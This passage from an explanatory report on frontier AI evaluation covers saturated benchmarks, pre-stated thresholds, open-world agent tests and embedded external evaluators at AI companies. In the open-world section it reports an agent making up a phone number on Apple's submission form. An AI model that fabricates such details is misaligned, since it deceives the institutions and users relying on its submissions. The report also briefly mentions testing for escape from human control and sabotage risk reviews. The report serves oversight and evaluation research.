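A margin of error based only on chance doesn't account for these choices. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed the uncertainty better than the interval around any one of them. Kapoor and colleagues recommend also reporting success against cost, so readers can judge whether a larger budget would have changed the result.

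### When to retire a test

Evaluators often have to replace saturated tests. According to Kapoor and colleagues, SWE-bench, τ-bench, Terminal-Bench, the reasoning test ARC-AGI and METR's time-horizon suite all gained successors within about two years. A developer that keeps using a saturated test may underestimate its model, because the test can't measure ability beyond what a top score requires.

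An audit can show where a test's ceiling lies. OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults in about 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. A company that knew this from the start could have decided to stop relying on the test once models scored, say, 80%.

Setting the rule in advance matters because a developer that can retire a test whenever it likes could drop one just before a model crosses the threshold. The rule also needs to cover the period before a replacement is ready. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quoted by Kapoor and colleagues, the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations." Under a cautious rule, such a model would count as having reached the threshold until a harder test showed otherwise. That could delay the release of a harmless model,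 so the company would have a good reason to pay for the replacement early.

Evaluators do not have to retire a test completely. When a puzzle suite no longer limits estimates for the strongest models, they can still use it to measure how far behind those models a new open-weight model is.

### Stating in advance what would change the decision

Even after evaluators repair a test, people can draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that evaluators should read their results the way scientists read an experiment. Batalis asks what the experiment measured and which claims that supports.

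One of her examples applies to the biology tests that OpenAI gave Astra. Finding errors that someone inserted into a published laboratory protocol isn't direct evidence that a model can help a user work out why a real experiment failed. The two abilities may overlap, but a developer that infers the second from the first needs evidence that they do.

Reporting standards are meant to make such gaps easier to see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on benchmark evaluations. The STREAM standard, to which METR staff contributed, sets out what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. As of November 2025, it covered chemical and biological weapons (METR, 2025).

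A reader can check a developer's decision only if the developer states its claim, its threat model and the result that would have changed the decision. In the hospital example, the developer could write before testing that it fears a small gang with few experts and wants to show that the model can't take such a gang from a staff account to the backup server. It could also write that 24 passes out of 40 would trigger stronger safeguards and that 16 to 23 would require a larger test. An outsider could then object to the threat model or the numbers, and the developer couldn't quietly move the threshold after seeing the score.

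Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows why the last item matters. Expert teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model hadn't reached its second biology threshold.

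In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. If 15 days is acceptable, readers can't tell whether 30 would be. A series of small increases could therefore take models well past a level the company would have rejected at the outset.

Disclosure takes little work compared with building new tests, though publishing details of biological threats can be dangerous. A company can still set a lenient threshold, but it has to do so publicly.

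### Open-world evaluations

Another approach is the open-world evaluation, in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and closely study how it works instead of aiming for a score. The agent usually works with live services and real users. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed the term in 2026 for experiments that several groups had already begun to run. In one, an Anthropic researcher had a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The experiment cost about $20,000, and few evaluators could afford to repeat it hundreds of times, as they would for an ordinary benchmark.

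In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork, which included security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms, than in the programming. After two practice runs to fix faults in the setup, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

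People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a scaffold crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went to the agent checking whether Apple had made a decision.

A close reading of the records revealed details that the result "app published" would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. Partway through the wait, it reorganised its work and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Apple's reviewers also approved the app with a sound switch that did nothing.

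The researchers told the agent about the evaluation, reasoning that this couldn't help it publish an app if it lacked the ability. For the same reason, success in an open-world evaluation is good evidence that an agent has a dangerous capability. Governments can learn of a capability this way before it becomes cheap and reliable.

A single run is poor evidence of how often an agent would succeed, since an agent that manages the task one time in twenty could happen to succeed on its only attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the method can't cleanly rank models, because repeated runs of one agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Other groups can't reproduce a run exactly, because the internet changes and a later agent might find a published account of the first attempt. Publishing the records still lets outsiders check the analysis.

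Kapoor and colleagues admit that blaming the crash on the infrastructure instead of the agent was a judgement call. How much human help an evaluator should allow on a dangerous task depends on the threat model. A person can restart a stalled attack in a test of misuse, as a criminal would, but not in a test of escape from human control.

Evaluators also can't run dangerous tasks entirely in the open world, but they could hire a company that agrees to be attacked, or build one detailed replica of its network. OpenAI took a similar approach in its expert-led tests of Astra on a few well-protected systems. A model's success on such a task shows that the danger is real, but failure on one expensive task can't rule it out, so open-world evaluations can only supplement benchmarks.

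### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can't run most of these checks unless the developer gives them early versions of the model, full run records and enough time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

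Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them as a first step towards slowing AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and others supported the idea within days. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

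Anthropic announced its first full arrangement, with the outside evaluator METR, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

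| Level | Access | Right to publish | Known participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its rivals, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The embedded team is separated from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects trade secrets but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's work.

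### Who chooses the evaluators and what they can publish

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It says AI companies shouldn't own evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on what they find. It also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, and for openness about where they disagree.

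METR meets the financial conditions better than most, because it is funded by individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty, the evaluator Anthropic had named first, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Whatever the quality of Faculty's work, that looks like the kind of commercial tie the letter warns against.

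Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them, which gives an evaluator that hopes for more access a reason to be lenient. Anthropic, for example, says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after seeing its current review. A trial period is a normal way to build trust with a new partner, but the company under review decides the outcome of this one.

Anthropic's Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication. The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets.

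Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports. But a contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A fact about how a model was trained can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk, so whoever decides what counts as confidential can keep that evidence out of a report.

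Reviewers can limit the harm from redactions by describing them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether they are seeing the main evidence, but it can't replace the evidence, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of acceleration at Anthropic showed.

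### Access and evidence

The main objection to the new arrangements is that access is not evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection and examines how to make the arrangements' results useful. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports the objection, because METR had too few sound results on long tasks, and an office at OpenAI wouldn't have provided more.

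Too little access is also a problem, as a METR review published on 20 October shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's August report. They relied solely on the report's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. After the company's comments, METR made only minor changes and left the review's conclusions unchanged.

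The review appeared five days after Anthropic announced the embedding terms, but the reviewers had started under the older arrangement. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence it presented, but they couldn't check that evidence against the company's records or look for anything the company had left out. Even full freedom to publish would therefore not have made the review an independent measurement.

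A second METR team examined a different section of the same risk report with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the two reviews covered different risks, comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access changed the outcome. But reviewers who have only a company's own account of its research speed can hardly dispute it.

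Access helps dangerous-capability testing most when it lets evaluators answer questions that outsiders otherwise can't. Training records could show whether a developer trained on an evaluator's tasks, and tests of unreleased versions could show whether the company chose a weak checkpoint. Having to share records can also lead a developer to discover problems, as happened when Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR. Access doesn't provide defended networks, human completion times for month-long tasks or laboratory trials with novices, which someone still has to build and pay for.

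Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one. The claim would then determine which records and tests the evaluator needs. Apollo Research also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions. Within days of METR's assessment of acceleration, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for speeding up AI research. thezvi thinks nobody could be confident in that decision given METR's evidence, but METR had no power to change it.
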